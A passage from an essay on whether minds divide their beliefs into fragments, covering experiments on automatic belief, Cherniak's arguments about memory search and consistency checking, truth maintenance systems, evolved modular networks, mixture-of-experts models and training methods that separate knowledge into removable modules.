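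This is good evidence that people can store both labels, but weaker evidence about whether belief or assessment comes first. Nobody interrupted the participants, and they knew they had to memorise what they saw, so they might have believed each claim for a moment and then recorded its label.

### Statements that people know something about

Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out in *You don't have to believe* that most of the support for Gilbert's model comes from experiments with fictitious facts. Participants know nothing about twyrins or glarks, so they can't check a statement about them until the experimenter labels it true or false. By contrast, according to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, people quickly recognise "soft soap is edible" as false even when distracted.

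The effect of interruption also depends on how informative a statement is when false. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be anything, but a person who doesn't own a television is unusual in a way that is easy to picture. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement marked true or false, and interrupted half of the trials with a tone. They found Gilbert's pattern for statements that are uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", but interruption did not make people worse at remembering falsehoods when the statements were informative when false, such as "this person owns a television".

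In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement about a person and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. After reading that someone "thinks that things turn out for the best", they might see "optimist". They took 626 milliseconds on average to recognise such words if the statement was marked true, 721 if it was marked false, and 698 if they did not yet know which it was. If people believe whatever they understand, they should have recognised the words as quickly after statements not yet marked as after those marked true.

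A defender of automatic acceptance could answer that people weakly believed the unlabelled statements and that the label "true" strengthened this belief. To test this, the experimenters would also have needed to measure how quickly people recognised the same words after unrelated statements.

Mandelbaum has two replies to the experiment with the faces. He argues first that people have to consider a statement before they can tell whether it would be informative if false. If they can stay neutral while they do that, it is odd that they then accept only the uninformative falsehoods. He also argues that people remember the labels on surprising statements better because they think about those statements for longer, since a person without a television raises questions that a person without a cup of tea does not.

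This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence from 1990. If people's memory for a label depends on how long they think about it, their answers at the end of an experiment are a poor guide to what they believed when they first understood the statement.

### Mandelbaum's defence and its price

Mandelbaum also uses evidence other than memory for labels. In one study he cites, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes and received invented scores. The experimenters had warned them beforehand that the scores would be false, but the scores still affected how good people thought they were at the task. Mandelbaum argues that people can't merely be following a rule of thumb to believe what they are told, because they would drop the rule once they knew it didn't apply.

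His treatment of this evidence is not entirely consistent. He says people failed to reject the scores because the experiment moved too quickly. But when he argues against the rule of thumb, he says people in such studies have as much time as they like to form their own view of their abilities. If they do, a defender of Spinoza's model also has to explain why they did not reject the scores.

He claims only that his theory is plausible and deserves further investigation. He also accepts some strange consequences, such as that anyone who considers the idea that dogs are made of paper believes it, at least weakly. Rejecting the idea creates a stronger belief that they are not, but the original belief may remain. He thinks we do not notice such beliefs because we cannot observe our beliefs directly and have to infer them. He expects someone who has just considered the idea that all dogs carry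 deadly viruses to sweat slightly near a dog, but he cites no experiment that tested this.

This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can explain the absence of any visible effect by saying that the belief was very weak. Bendaña and Mandelbaum consider it the best existing model of the evidence on how people acquire beliefs, but concede that it is "still controversial". The theory gives Egan only limited help. A mind might need to contain a rejected belief that persists, but it gains little by doing so if the belief is too weak to influence behaviour.

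### Seeing and being told

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that hearing someone shout about a charging rhinoceros may be much like seeing one. An animal that checked everything it saw before reacting would probably not survive for long, and our ability to understand speech may have developed from our ability to perceive. This is a reasonable conjecture, but speech differs from sight because speakers can lie and listeners often have time to consider what they hear. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people believe what they see. Even the experiment with smiling faces tested whether women remembered what the experimenters had told them about each man.

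Visual illusions are better evidence about perception than about belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even after you have measured them and even when nothing is distracting you. Philosophers disagree about whether this lasting impression is a belief or only a "seeming", a different kind of mental state.

Quilty-Dunn argues that a person may keep a belief she does not endorse, meaning one she does not regard as her own view and would not defend. He thinks the two accounts make different predictions, because a belief that the lines are unequal could lead directly to further conclusions and actions, whereas a seeming would first have to produce some other state. He suggests measuring how long people take to judge the illusory claim false, since a lingering belief should slow them down, but he had not yet run the experiment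 when he wrote. A delay would not settle the question, because a conflict between what people know and how things look might also slow them down. He also cites Gilbert's results in support of automatic perceptual belief, but that support is now weaker.

### If acceptance is only frequent, or only perceptual

If people often accept statements before checking them, but mainly when they are distracted or know little about the subject, containing these beliefs could still be useful, but extra processing power would reduce the need. In the experiment on prison sentences, the false details made a difference of six years among distracted readers. Among readers who could give the text their full attention, the difference was only one year and not statistically significant.

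If instead only perception produces beliefs automatically, Egan's argument keeps its best case, because no amount of thought makes the Müller-Lyer lines look equal. But Quilty-Dunn suggests that perceptual belief is automatic partly because comparing everything we see with everything we know would be impractical. If so, a much faster mind might never have needed such a mechanism, although extra speed would not remove it from a mind that already had it.

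The argument would also cover much less of what people believe. A mind would have reason to isolate the false beliefs that illusions produce, but not to divide up what it has learned from books and conversation. And if people who know about an illusion still see it but don't believe it, even that reason disappears.

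## Cherniak's case: a man lights a match to look into a gasoline tank

Egan's argument is about minds that form some of their beliefs badly. Cherniak's applies even to a mind whose beliefs are all true, if it has too many to think about at once. His main example is Smith, who wants to see whether a gasoline tank is empty. The tank is dark inside, so he lights a match and holds it nearby while he looks.

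Smith is not suicidal, and he knows enough to see the danger. He knows that an open flame can ignite gasoline, and he would not touch the tip of his lit match, so he also knows that it has an open flame. Cherniak suggests that Smith has filed these beliefs under different subjects, one under ways of setting things alight and the other under ways of lighting things up. Because Smith wanted more light, he searched only what he knows about light and did not use his knowledge of ignition, as he would when building a bonfire.

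It is simpler to suppose that Smith believed all along that his match had a flame, and failed to use that belief, than to say he lacked the belief when he held the match near the tank. Cherniak argues that if we explained every lapse as a missing belief, we would have to describe people as constantly losing and regaining beliefs for no reason.

Careful people make the same kind of mistake. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould causes clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing there. They did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that stops bacteria. Cherniak argues that they missed this possibility because they had stored the fact about mould with practical advice on contamination, and the fact about clear spots with microbiological theory.

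These explanations are easy to produce after the fact, because we can invent a pair of headings for any connection that somebody missed. But Cherniak also argues more generally that a large memory needs headings of some kind, and this argument does not depend on whether he is right about Smith or the microbiologists.

### Why search by subject

The argument starts from the difference between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds about six items, such as randomly chosen words, and loses them within half a minute unless the person rehearses them. Long-term memory has no practical limit. In the model Cherniak takes from psychology, a belief can guide an action or serve as a premise only while it is in short-term memory, and the person's other beliefs are inactive.

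To act sensibly, a person therefore has to recall the right beliefs at the right time. Recalling beliefs at random would almost never work, and searching all of long-term memory would usually take so long that the chance to act would pass. The person therefore has to search only part of memory, and choose that part better than chance would. This is possible only if beliefs that are likely to be relevant to each other are stored together, which means sorting them by subject. A person who searches by subject will then tend to miss connections between beliefs stored under different subjects. Cherniak thinks this trade-off is worthwhile, and concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality".

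An invented example shows how much time sorting can save. Suppose a mind has a million beliefs, divided into fragments of equal size, each with a heading. To find a belief, it reads the headings until it reaches the right one, then reads through that fragment.

| Beliefs in each fragment | Number of fragments | Most steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
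| 100,000 | 10 | 100,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |

With *N* beliefs in fragments of size *s*, the search takes at most *N*/*s* + *s* steps, which is smallest when *s* is the square root of *N*. Nesting fragments inside larger ones shortens the search further. With ten headings at each of six levels, the mind would need at most 60 steps. But it would miss the belief if it chose wrongly at any level, so with 95 per cent accuracy at each level, it would find the belief only about 74 per cent of the time.

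Cherniak describes four ways a mind can organize its beliefs badly. If it has no divisions, it is equally likely to recall any belief alongside any other, and spreads its attention over too many of them. If it has too many small, sharply separated fragments, it rarely brings together the beliefs it needs. If it has a few large fragments sealed off from each other, each may work well alone, but the result is more like several people than one. Finally, its fragments can be sensible in size and number but have boundaries in the wrong places, so that unrelated beliefs end up together.

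The best way to divide memory depends on how fast a person can search it and on what they believe and want, so the argument does not show that human memory is optimal. A firefighter, for instance, would benefit from storing everything about flames together.

### How does the mind choose where to look?

Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, raises a difficulty for dividing memory by subject. A mind must work out which subject its situation belongs to before it can search, and must judge what a new belief will be relevant to later before it can file it. Both tasks seem to require an overview of the whole memory, which the division was supposed to make unnecessary.

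Checking every belief for relevance is itself an exhaustive search. Stephens retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that illustrates this. A robot's spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and the robot's designers have programmed it to ignore irrelevant facts. The robot starts to list the facts it should ignore, and is still adding to the list when the bomb goes off.

Cherniak argues that a person must sometimes choose what to think about without deliberating first, because deliberating about every such choice would lead to an infinite regress. He suggests that natural selection ended the regress by making some inquiries automatic. This explains how a mind could choose a subject without first surveying the options, but not why it chooses so well. Cherniak needs only the weaker claim that these choices are better than chance, and Smith's mistake is the sort of failure we should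 expect from a habit that usually works.

Some evidence suggests that people consult only part of what they know. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people guessed, for example, what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They were then unexpectedly asked to guess again, some immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was typically closer to the truth than either guess, especially after the three-week delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people drew on different fragments each time, so their errors partly cancelled out. But the result doesn't require partial search, because errors would also partly cancel out if people consulted everything they knew both times and each guess included some random error.

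### The cost of checking everything

Besides finding relevant beliefs, a mind that learns something new has to check whether the new belief fits with the others. Comparing beliefs two at a time can miss contradictions. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton are consistent with each other, but all three together are inconsistent.

A truth table can check whether a whole set of beliefs is consistent. It lists every possible combination of true and false for the simple statements that the beliefs mention. If no row makes all the beliefs true, they are inconsistent. A table for *n* simple statements has 2ⁿ rows, so each further statement doubles the work. A mind that doubles its speed can therefore handle only one more statement in the same time, and a mind a million times faster could handle about 20 more.

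Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagines an ideal computer that checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. It has been running since the big bang, which he puts at 20 billion years ago. Light could cross a proton about 3 × 10²³ times a second, and 20 billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could have checked about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows by now. That is just enough to finish a table for 137 statements, which has about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows, but not one for 138, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, about 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit by only one statement.

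The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats a version of this calculation from Cherniak's 1986 book, *Minimal Rationality*, but misdescribes it. The article says that a person with 140 beliefs has about 1.4 × 10⁴² pairs of beliefs to check. That is the number of rows in a truth table for 140 statements. The number of pairs is only 9,730. A patient person could check them all, but Lewis's beliefs would have passed that check.

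Truth tables are also a slow method. Computer programs can often check sets that mention many thousands of statements by ruling out huge blocks of rows at once. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which would mean that no such method exists. Cherniak points out that for a richer logic, which includes words such as "all" and "some", the logician Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can settle every question about what follows from what, however long it runs.

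Checking beliefs for consistency takes time that a person could spend on something else. This is a problem for the view that full consistency is still the ideal and that people reason better the closer they get to it. If Smith spent the afternoon comparing his beliefs about birds with his beliefs about tax, he would be closer to full consistency but just as likely to light a match to look into a gasoline tank.

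This also bears on the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but also believes, because everyone makes mistakes, that at least one of them is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true. Yet Cherniak argues that it is reasonable for a person to believe that at least one of all her beliefs is false, since so large a set is very likely to be inconsistent already. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Stephens quotes, also thought the author is justified.

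### The cost of probabilities

The demands on memory and computation grow just as quickly if a mind assigns probabilities to its beliefs. Thirty propositions can be true or false in 2³⁰ combinations, and a full assignment gives each combination a probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and the mind has to store 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or 1,073,741,823. When it learns that one of the propositions is true, it has to set half of the probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

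If the mind instead divides the propositions into three groups of ten and treats the groups as independent, each group needs 2¹⁰ − 1 numbers, for a total of 3,069. When the mind learns something about one group, it has to revise only that group's 1,024 combinations.

A mind that divides its beliefs into separate groups loses every dependence between the groups. Suppose rain and a late bus each have a 50 per cent chance, and there is a 40 per cent chance of both. If it rains, the chance of a late bus should rise to 80 per cent. A mind that has put the weather in one group and the buses in another will still think the chance is 50 per cent after seeing rain.

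The mind can recover some of these dependences with relatively few numbers. Suppose that the three groups concern the roads, the garden and the house, and that they affect each other only through whether there was a frost. The mind needs one number for the probability of frost and two sets of numbers for each group, one for frost and one for no frost. That makes 1 + 3 × 2 × 1,023 = 6,139 numbers, compared with more than two billion for a full assignment over all 31 propositions. A person with this mind who sees ice on the pond can infer that there was probably a frost and that the roads are probably slippery. The work of updating is therefore a reason to limit the connections between groups, but not to remove them all.

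### What more power would change

Cherniak's argument applies to a more powerful mind more strongly for some tasks than for others. He estimates that a person has about 2.3 million items of knowledge, including concepts, facts, goals and memories of particular events. A computer that made a billion comparisons a second could search all of them in about two thousandths of a second, so there would be little reason to divide them just to speed up the search. Comparing every pair, however, would take about 44 minutes, and every set of three about 64 years.

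As a mind gets faster, it can therefore search its memory quickly long before it can check every combination of its beliefs. But a mind that became ten times faster and also learned ten times as much would take just as long to search its memory, and would have far more combinations to check.

But the difficulty of checking everything does not alone justify fragments. A mind with this limit could keep all its beliefs available and check the combinations that seemed most important. It could also list each belief under several headings, as a library catalogue does, so that Smith would find his belief about matches under both light and fire. Many trained networks use all their weights on every input and have no such search to shorten, although changing those weights has its own drawbacks.

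### Finding contradictions between fragments

Logic offers a way to divide beliefs with little effort and without leaving contradictions between the parts. It relies on the interpolation theorem, which William Craig proved in the 1950s. In one version, which van Benthem (2025) explains in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, if two bodies of belief contradict each other, then some statement in their shared vocabulary follows from one body and its negation follows from the other.

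Suppose Anna keeps her beliefs about work and her beliefs about her family in separate fragments. At work she believes that the audit is on Monday, and that if it is, she will be in Leeds that day. At home she believes that the school play is on Monday, and that if it is, she will not be in Leeds that day. The only statement that appears in both fragments is "Anna will be in Leeds on Monday". Her work beliefs imply it and her family beliefs imply its negation, so she can find the conflict by comparing what each fragment implies about Leeds.

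This can save a lot of work. If each fragment mentions ten simple statements and they share one, a single truth table for all 19 statements has 524,288 rows, while two separate tables have 2,048 rows in total. Anna can use each table to see whether it allows the shared statement to be true, false or either, and then compare the results. The method takes little work only when the overlap is small, because she would have to compare four combinations if the fragments shared two statements and 1,024 if they shared ten.

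Smith's beliefs were consistent, so looking for contradictions would not have helped him. He failed to draw a conclusion that required beliefs from two fragments. But Craig's theorem also implies that when one fragment helps prove a conclusion stated in the other's vocabulary, it can do so through statements that use only the vocabulary they share. Smith needed to carry over only the statement that there was an open flame near the tank. He could then have drawn the conclusion from that statement and what he knew about ignition.

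That works only if he used the same concept in both fragments. If he thought of the match only as a light when he looked into the tank, the fragments shared no relevant concept, and comparing them would have revealed nothing.

Comparing fragments two at a time can also fail when there are more than two. Suppose Lewis had stored each of his three beliefs about Princeton separately. No two of them conflict, but he could combine his belief about the street's direction with his belief that the street and the railway were parallel, and conclude that the railway ran east–west, which contradicts his third belief. So a mind needs to pass conclusions between its fragments as well as compare them. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable statement exists. It might be very long or take a very long time to find.

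### Splitting a language

The logician Rohit Parikh took the idea further by asking when beliefs can be divided into parts that share no vocabulary. On the definition van Benthem gives, a division of the vocabulary splits a body of beliefs if we can replace the beliefs with separate statements, each using the vocabulary of only one part, without changing what follows from them. Any body of beliefs with a finite vocabulary has exactly one split with the largest possible number of parts.

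Suppose Ben believes that the house is warm if and only if the boiler is working, and that if the train is late, the meeting has moved. These beliefs contain four simple statements, but they split into one part about the boiler and the house and another about the train and the meeting. Ben can use two truth tables with four rows each instead of one with 16. If he learns that the boiler has failed, he can conclude that the house is cold without reconsidering the meeting. As long as each part is consistent, the parts cannot contradict each other, because they share no vocabulary.

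Now suppose that before the boiler failed, Ben had checked it, found it working, and concluded that the house was warm. His beliefs about the boiler and the house then amounted to two separate facts, that the boiler was working and that the house was warm. Together, these facts imply everything that followed from his original beliefs on the subject, including the connection between the boiler and the warmth of the house. The finest split therefore puts the boiler in one part and the warmth of the house in another.

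If Ben then learns that the boiler has failed and revises only the part about the boiler, he will still believe that the house is warm. His beliefs will be consistent, but he will have kept a conclusion after losing his only reason for it. The split depends on what his beliefs imply, not on how he arrived at them.

### Corrections that do not spread

Ben's mistake shows a general problem with local updating. A boundary between fragments that stops an error from spreading, as in Egan's quarantine, can also stop a correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that people normally update one fragment at a time, and that this explains why responses people and animals have unlearned in one place can return in another.

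In a typical experiment, a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and starts to salivate when it hears the bell. The experimenters move the dog to a second room and ring the bell repeatedly without giving it food, until it stops salivating. When they take it back to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again, although nothing has taught it that the food is back. People show the same effect. Researchers have found it even after 160 trials of unlearning. An unlearned response can also return after enough time has passed, without a change of place.

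On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the dog stored the connection between bell and food in a fragment for the first room, and that fragment did not change because it was inactive during the lessons in the second room.

But the dog may not be making a mistake. It has learned only that the bell does not mean food in the second room. Even 160 trials there provide little evidence about the first room, where food followed every previous bell. A unified believer who remembered where each thing had happened might also expect food in the first room, so this result, like the one with the two lists of objects, can be explained without separate stores.

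An experiment that Anderson and Kellam published in 1992 is harder to explain this way. They asked people to think about how a liking for risk might be connected with being a firefighter, which led people to form beliefs about the connection. The experimenters then showed them graphs of data that directly contradicted those beliefs. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, people understood and accepted the data and relied on it to answer general questions, but went back to their original beliefs when the questions were about concrete cases. The general finding applies to the concrete cases too, so people had no good reason to use it for only one kind of question.

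Correcting a belief is harder still if a mind has stored it more than once. Bendaña and Mandelbaum imagine someone who learns in a café that warblers pass through New York in May. She stores this with what she knows about the café. If she is keen to see warblers, she may also copy it to a fragment about birds. The copy makes the information easier to find. But if she later hears that she had the month wrong, she has two beliefs to correct, and correcting one may not change the other.

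They propose that the beliefs people find hardest to give up are those with the most copies. They use the same idea to explain why experimenters can reduce a person's unconscious bias but often find that it has returned when they test again after a short delay. On this account, the experiment changed only one copy of the belief. That would explain the pattern, but so would a single belief that changed only temporarily.

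Keeping several copies of a belief therefore makes it faster to find but slower to revise. Copies help someone who looks things up often and rarely has to correct them, but someone whose information changes every week will spend much of her time hunting for out-of-date versions.

### Programs that remember their reasons

Computer scientists have developed another way to make corrections spread, which does not require dividing beliefs. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that records the reasons for each belief. Another program draws conclusions and sends each one to Doyle's program with the beliefs it rests on. If one of those beliefs later turns out to be wrong, Doyle's program uses its records to withdraw every conclusion that depended on it and has no other support.

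Such a program would have prevented Ben's mistake. It would have recorded that his belief about the house rested on his belief that the boiler was working. When the boiler failed, it would have withdrawn both beliefs, or only the one about the boiler if it had also recorded a thermometer reading that supported the belief about the house. The absence of a belief can also serve as a reason. For example, the program could assume that the boiler is working until somebody reports a fault.

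Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that can work with many consistent sets of assumptions at once. It labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions sufficient to support it, and lists the combinations that lead to contradictions. Given Lewis's beliefs about Princeton as three assumptions, it would record that any two can be true together but all three cannot. That leaves three consistent pictures of the town. Two are the maps Egan attributes to Lewis, and in the third the street and the railway are not parallel.

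De Kleer's program therefore stores information much as a fragmented believer does, but it also records which assumptions separate the pictures. If it were told that the street and the railway were not parallel, it could immediately find and drop every conclusion, in any map, that depended on their being parallel.

These records can take a lot of storage and time. Doyle's program has to store something for every step of reasoning and then follow the records. In de Kleer's program, 30 assumptions have more than a billion possible combinations. The program leaves a combination out of a conclusion's label if a smaller part of it is enough to support the conclusion, but in the worst case a single label could still contain about 155 million combinations. In practice there are usually far fewer. Neither program can detect by itself that two statements conflict, so the reasoning program still has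 to find the contradictions.

Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people do not keep such records. Most of us cannot remember how we first learned that Paris is the capital of France, or what persuaded us that a colleague was unreliable. Keeping track of all our reasons would clutter our memories. If we had to give up every belief whose original grounds we had forgotten, we would lose nearly all our beliefs. Harman therefore thought that we may keep a belief until we have a positive reason to think our grounds for it were bad.

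This explains how people can lose their evidence for a belief and still hold it. Someone who learns that a newspaper report was false may not remember that it was her only reason for distrusting a politician. Her distrust will then survive even if her beliefs are not fragmented and she can recall all of them, because she has no record of how the two beliefs are connected. A mind with more memory could keep more of these records, and so correct itself more thoroughly without dividing its beliefs.

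Records would be less useful in Egan's bent pencil case. Harman also proposed that it is pointless to give up a belief we would immediately get back, for instance by repeating the reasoning behind it. Stephens points out that this causes trouble if experience alone can restore a belief. A program with perfect records could withdraw the belief that the pencil is bent and everything that followed from it, but it would have to do so again every time it looked at the pencil.

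## Simulated and trained networks: when do separate parts form?

Even if a network would be better off divided, for Egan's reason or Cherniak's, some process still has to divide it.

Biologists faced this problem with modularity long before large language models existed. Animal brains are modular, and so are many networks of chemical reactions inside cells. Evolution can change one part of a modular network without upsetting the rest, but this helps only when circumstances change, so the benefit may be too weak to explain why modules evolved. Researchers therefore evolved simulated networks to find out which selection pressures produce modules.

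### Breeding networks with parts

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported that one such pressure comes from goals that keep changing but always combine the same subproblems. Networks given these goals became modular and adapted quickly to each change. Networks with a fixed goal did not become modular, and they adapted more slowly when the goal changed.

It is less clear how much of the modularity in nature this explains. One team found that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions that link. The effect also depends on goals changing in the right way and at the right speed.

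*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a pressure toward separate parts that works even if the goal never changes. Connections between nerve cells take material to build and energy to use, so the study penalized simulated networks for their connections. Each network received patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. Some patterns on each half counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both halves contained one. In every generation, the program copied the better networks more often, with random changes.

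In 50 trials, only correct answers counted. In another 50, the total squared length of a network's connections also counted, a quarter of the time. Each trial lasted 25,000 generations. The modularity score, Q, compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
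| Trials with separate left and right parts | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to adapt to a new goal | 65 | 3 |

The new goal in the last row was to report an object on either side.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks that solved the task perfectly at almost every combination, including many with high connection costs and little modularity. Selection for correct answers alone therefore did not favor modularity. Adding a penalty for connections did, because the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. These modular networks also adapted faster, although they had not been selected for that.

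The penalty made networks somewhat more modular even when the task, reporting whether any four pixels were on, had no natural parts. So a network can have modules that do not match any division in its task.

Modules can also protect what a network has already learned. Learning a second task often changes a network's weights in ways that destroy its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Summer and winter each lasted five days and had four different foods, with none in common. Each animal lived for three years, so it did better if it remembered the summer foods after winter.

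After 20,000 generations, animals that evolved with a penalty on network connections scored 0.94, and those that evolved without it scored 0.78. A perfect score is 1, and an animal that ate everything would score 0.5. The first group's networks were slightly more modular, with a Q of 0.25 compared with 0.20. To check that memory explained the difference in scores, the experimenters reran the simulation and, at the end of each season, erased what the animals had learned. Both groups then scored 0.91.

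This is good evidence that the penalty on connections helped by reducing forgetting, but weaker evidence that modules were responsible. The penalty also cut the typical number of connections from 82 to about 35, and Ellefsen and colleagues accept that having fewer connections may itself reduce forgetting. The networks also had units that could switch learning on and off in particular connections. Without those units, networks did not do well with or without the penalty, which raised the score only from 0.70 to 0.72.

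Ordinary training includes neither of these features. Gradient descent, the method it uses to adjust weights, does not normally penalise a network for each connection, although many training programs penalise large weights. It also does not usually include a way to switch off learning in the parts of a network that hold older skills.

### The same picture from two networks

A network trained by gradient descent can behave just like an evolved one but be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture that shows everything the network does.

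The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed. The second began with random weights, and gradient descent trained it to reproduce the first one's picture.

The experimenters also drew a picture of what each unit in the networks was doing. In the evolved network, the skull's left–right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and different units handled the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides did not match until the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network just distorted the picture.

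Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because the network has separate mechanisms for the two sides of the skull when one would do for both, and "entangled" because these mechanisms interfere with each other. Gradient descent therefore duplicated a piece of knowledge without putting the copies in separate modules.

Gradient descent may not be the cause of this disorder. The evolved network descended from many earlier networks whose pictures people had liked and chosen, while the trained network had one fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed target would often produce the same disorder. The result also comes from networks that draw one skull, so it may not hold for a language model with billions of weights.

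### Do experts have subjects?

Some large language models have separate parts because engineers built them that way. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the experts and selects only a few to process it. This gives the model more weights without using all of them on every token.

Despite the name, engineers usually don't assign each expert a subject such as biology or law. The router learns which experts to use in the same training that teaches the model to predict text, typically with an added rule that stops it from overusing a few of them.

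Researchers have disagreed about what the experts learn. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the text that activated them most, then tested the descriptions on new text. They concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, instead of whole subjects.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. In each of ten models, they picked the expert that seemed most specific to mathematics and tripled the weight the router gave it. All ten models then did 3 to 45 per cent better on a sample of mathematics questions.

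This shows that one expert can matter a great deal to a model's mathematical ability, but not that the expert is specific to mathematics. The expert was chosen using a score that combines how often the router uses an expert on mathematical text with how strongly that expert favours the most important tokens there. The score doesn't compare mathematics with other subjects, so an expert that also handled important tokens in biology and history could score just as well.

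The amount of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much weight routers gave each expert on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of the experts met the threshold for a language preference, but only about a quarter did in a Nemotron model. The threshold was low, so many of these experts may still be used heavily in both languages.

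Some of the disagreement may come from treating each expert as a whole. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked at units inside the experts that responded to only one subject. For every subject, in every layer it tested, the study found experts where that subject's units made up a larger share of these single-subject units than they did overall. For example, law units might make up 30 per cent in one expert but 10 per cent across all experts. The same experts also served other subjects.

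These results suggest that ordinary training produces preferences, but not a clean division by subject. Even a clean division would not make a model fragmented, because the router chooses again for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, so a single answer can draw on many experts. Information would be missing from an answer only if the question's wording led the router away from the experts that held it. Researchers could test for this by finding a fact that depends on a few experts and rewording the question until the router chose others.

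### Training that forces information apart

Other researchers have tried to make networks divide by subject, usually to remove dangerous knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets each training example change only a chosen part of the network, although the whole network can still be used to make the prediction.

The first test used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. Pictures of the digits 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 trained only the last 16. A second network, given only the last 16 numbers, could redraw 5 to 9, but its drawings of 0 to 4 all looked much the same. Ordinary training gave no sign of such a division. A network trained on only half of the digits could also redraw the others quite well, because it had learned about strokes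 and curves that all digits share.

Separating knowledge was harder in a language model. Cloud and colleagues took a model with 0.7 billion weights and confined learning from 20 tokens, such as "influenza" and "RNA", to a small region. Deleting the region increased the model's prediction error by 1.69 on dangerous biology texts and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text, so the region was clearly also used to predict ordinary text. After a little retraining on ordinary text, and then on two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text. The method had therefore separated some knowledge of biology, but this was visible only after the retraining.

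*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) helps explain the damage. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 children's stories, plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. They then tried to delete the units that stored the repeated stories, which harmed the model's general ability to predict stories. Deletion did less harm when the memorised text consisted of random tokens, which have little in common with ordinary language.

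They also proved, for a simplified network and under some assumptions, that gradient descent stores a natural text using the same features the network uses for language in general, even if separate features are available. When they forced the repeated stories into separate units, the model became worse at predicting new stories. Deleting those units made it worse still, because the rest of the network had come to rely on them.

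Later methods do better because they keep a large part of the network shared. Ghosal and colleagues let every story train the shared units and gave each repeated story a few extra units that were active only for that story. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, removing the extra units eliminated more than half of the advantage that repeated stories had over new ones. The model still predicted new stories as well as one trained normally.

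Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, separated Spanish from English, and biology from the rest of Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, the separation increased the computation needed to learn everything else by about 6 per cent. In the bilingual models, less Spanish leaked into the English part as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

The most extensive tests come from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model a large shared core and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module, but trained the core only half of the time. The model performed almost as well as an ordinary one on general text. When they switched off a subject's module, the model lost much of its ability in that subject.

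The experiment with children's stories shows how much knowledge different topics have in common. With the module for deadline stories switched off, the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. A model that had never seen a deadline story did as well as an ordinary model after 65 per cent. Most of what a model needs to predict these stories also helps it predict others, so no way of separating the topics could remove that knowledge without making the model worse at the rest. An older design that gave each topic its own module and had no shared core did badly when some topics had little text, because every module had to learn basic language for itself.

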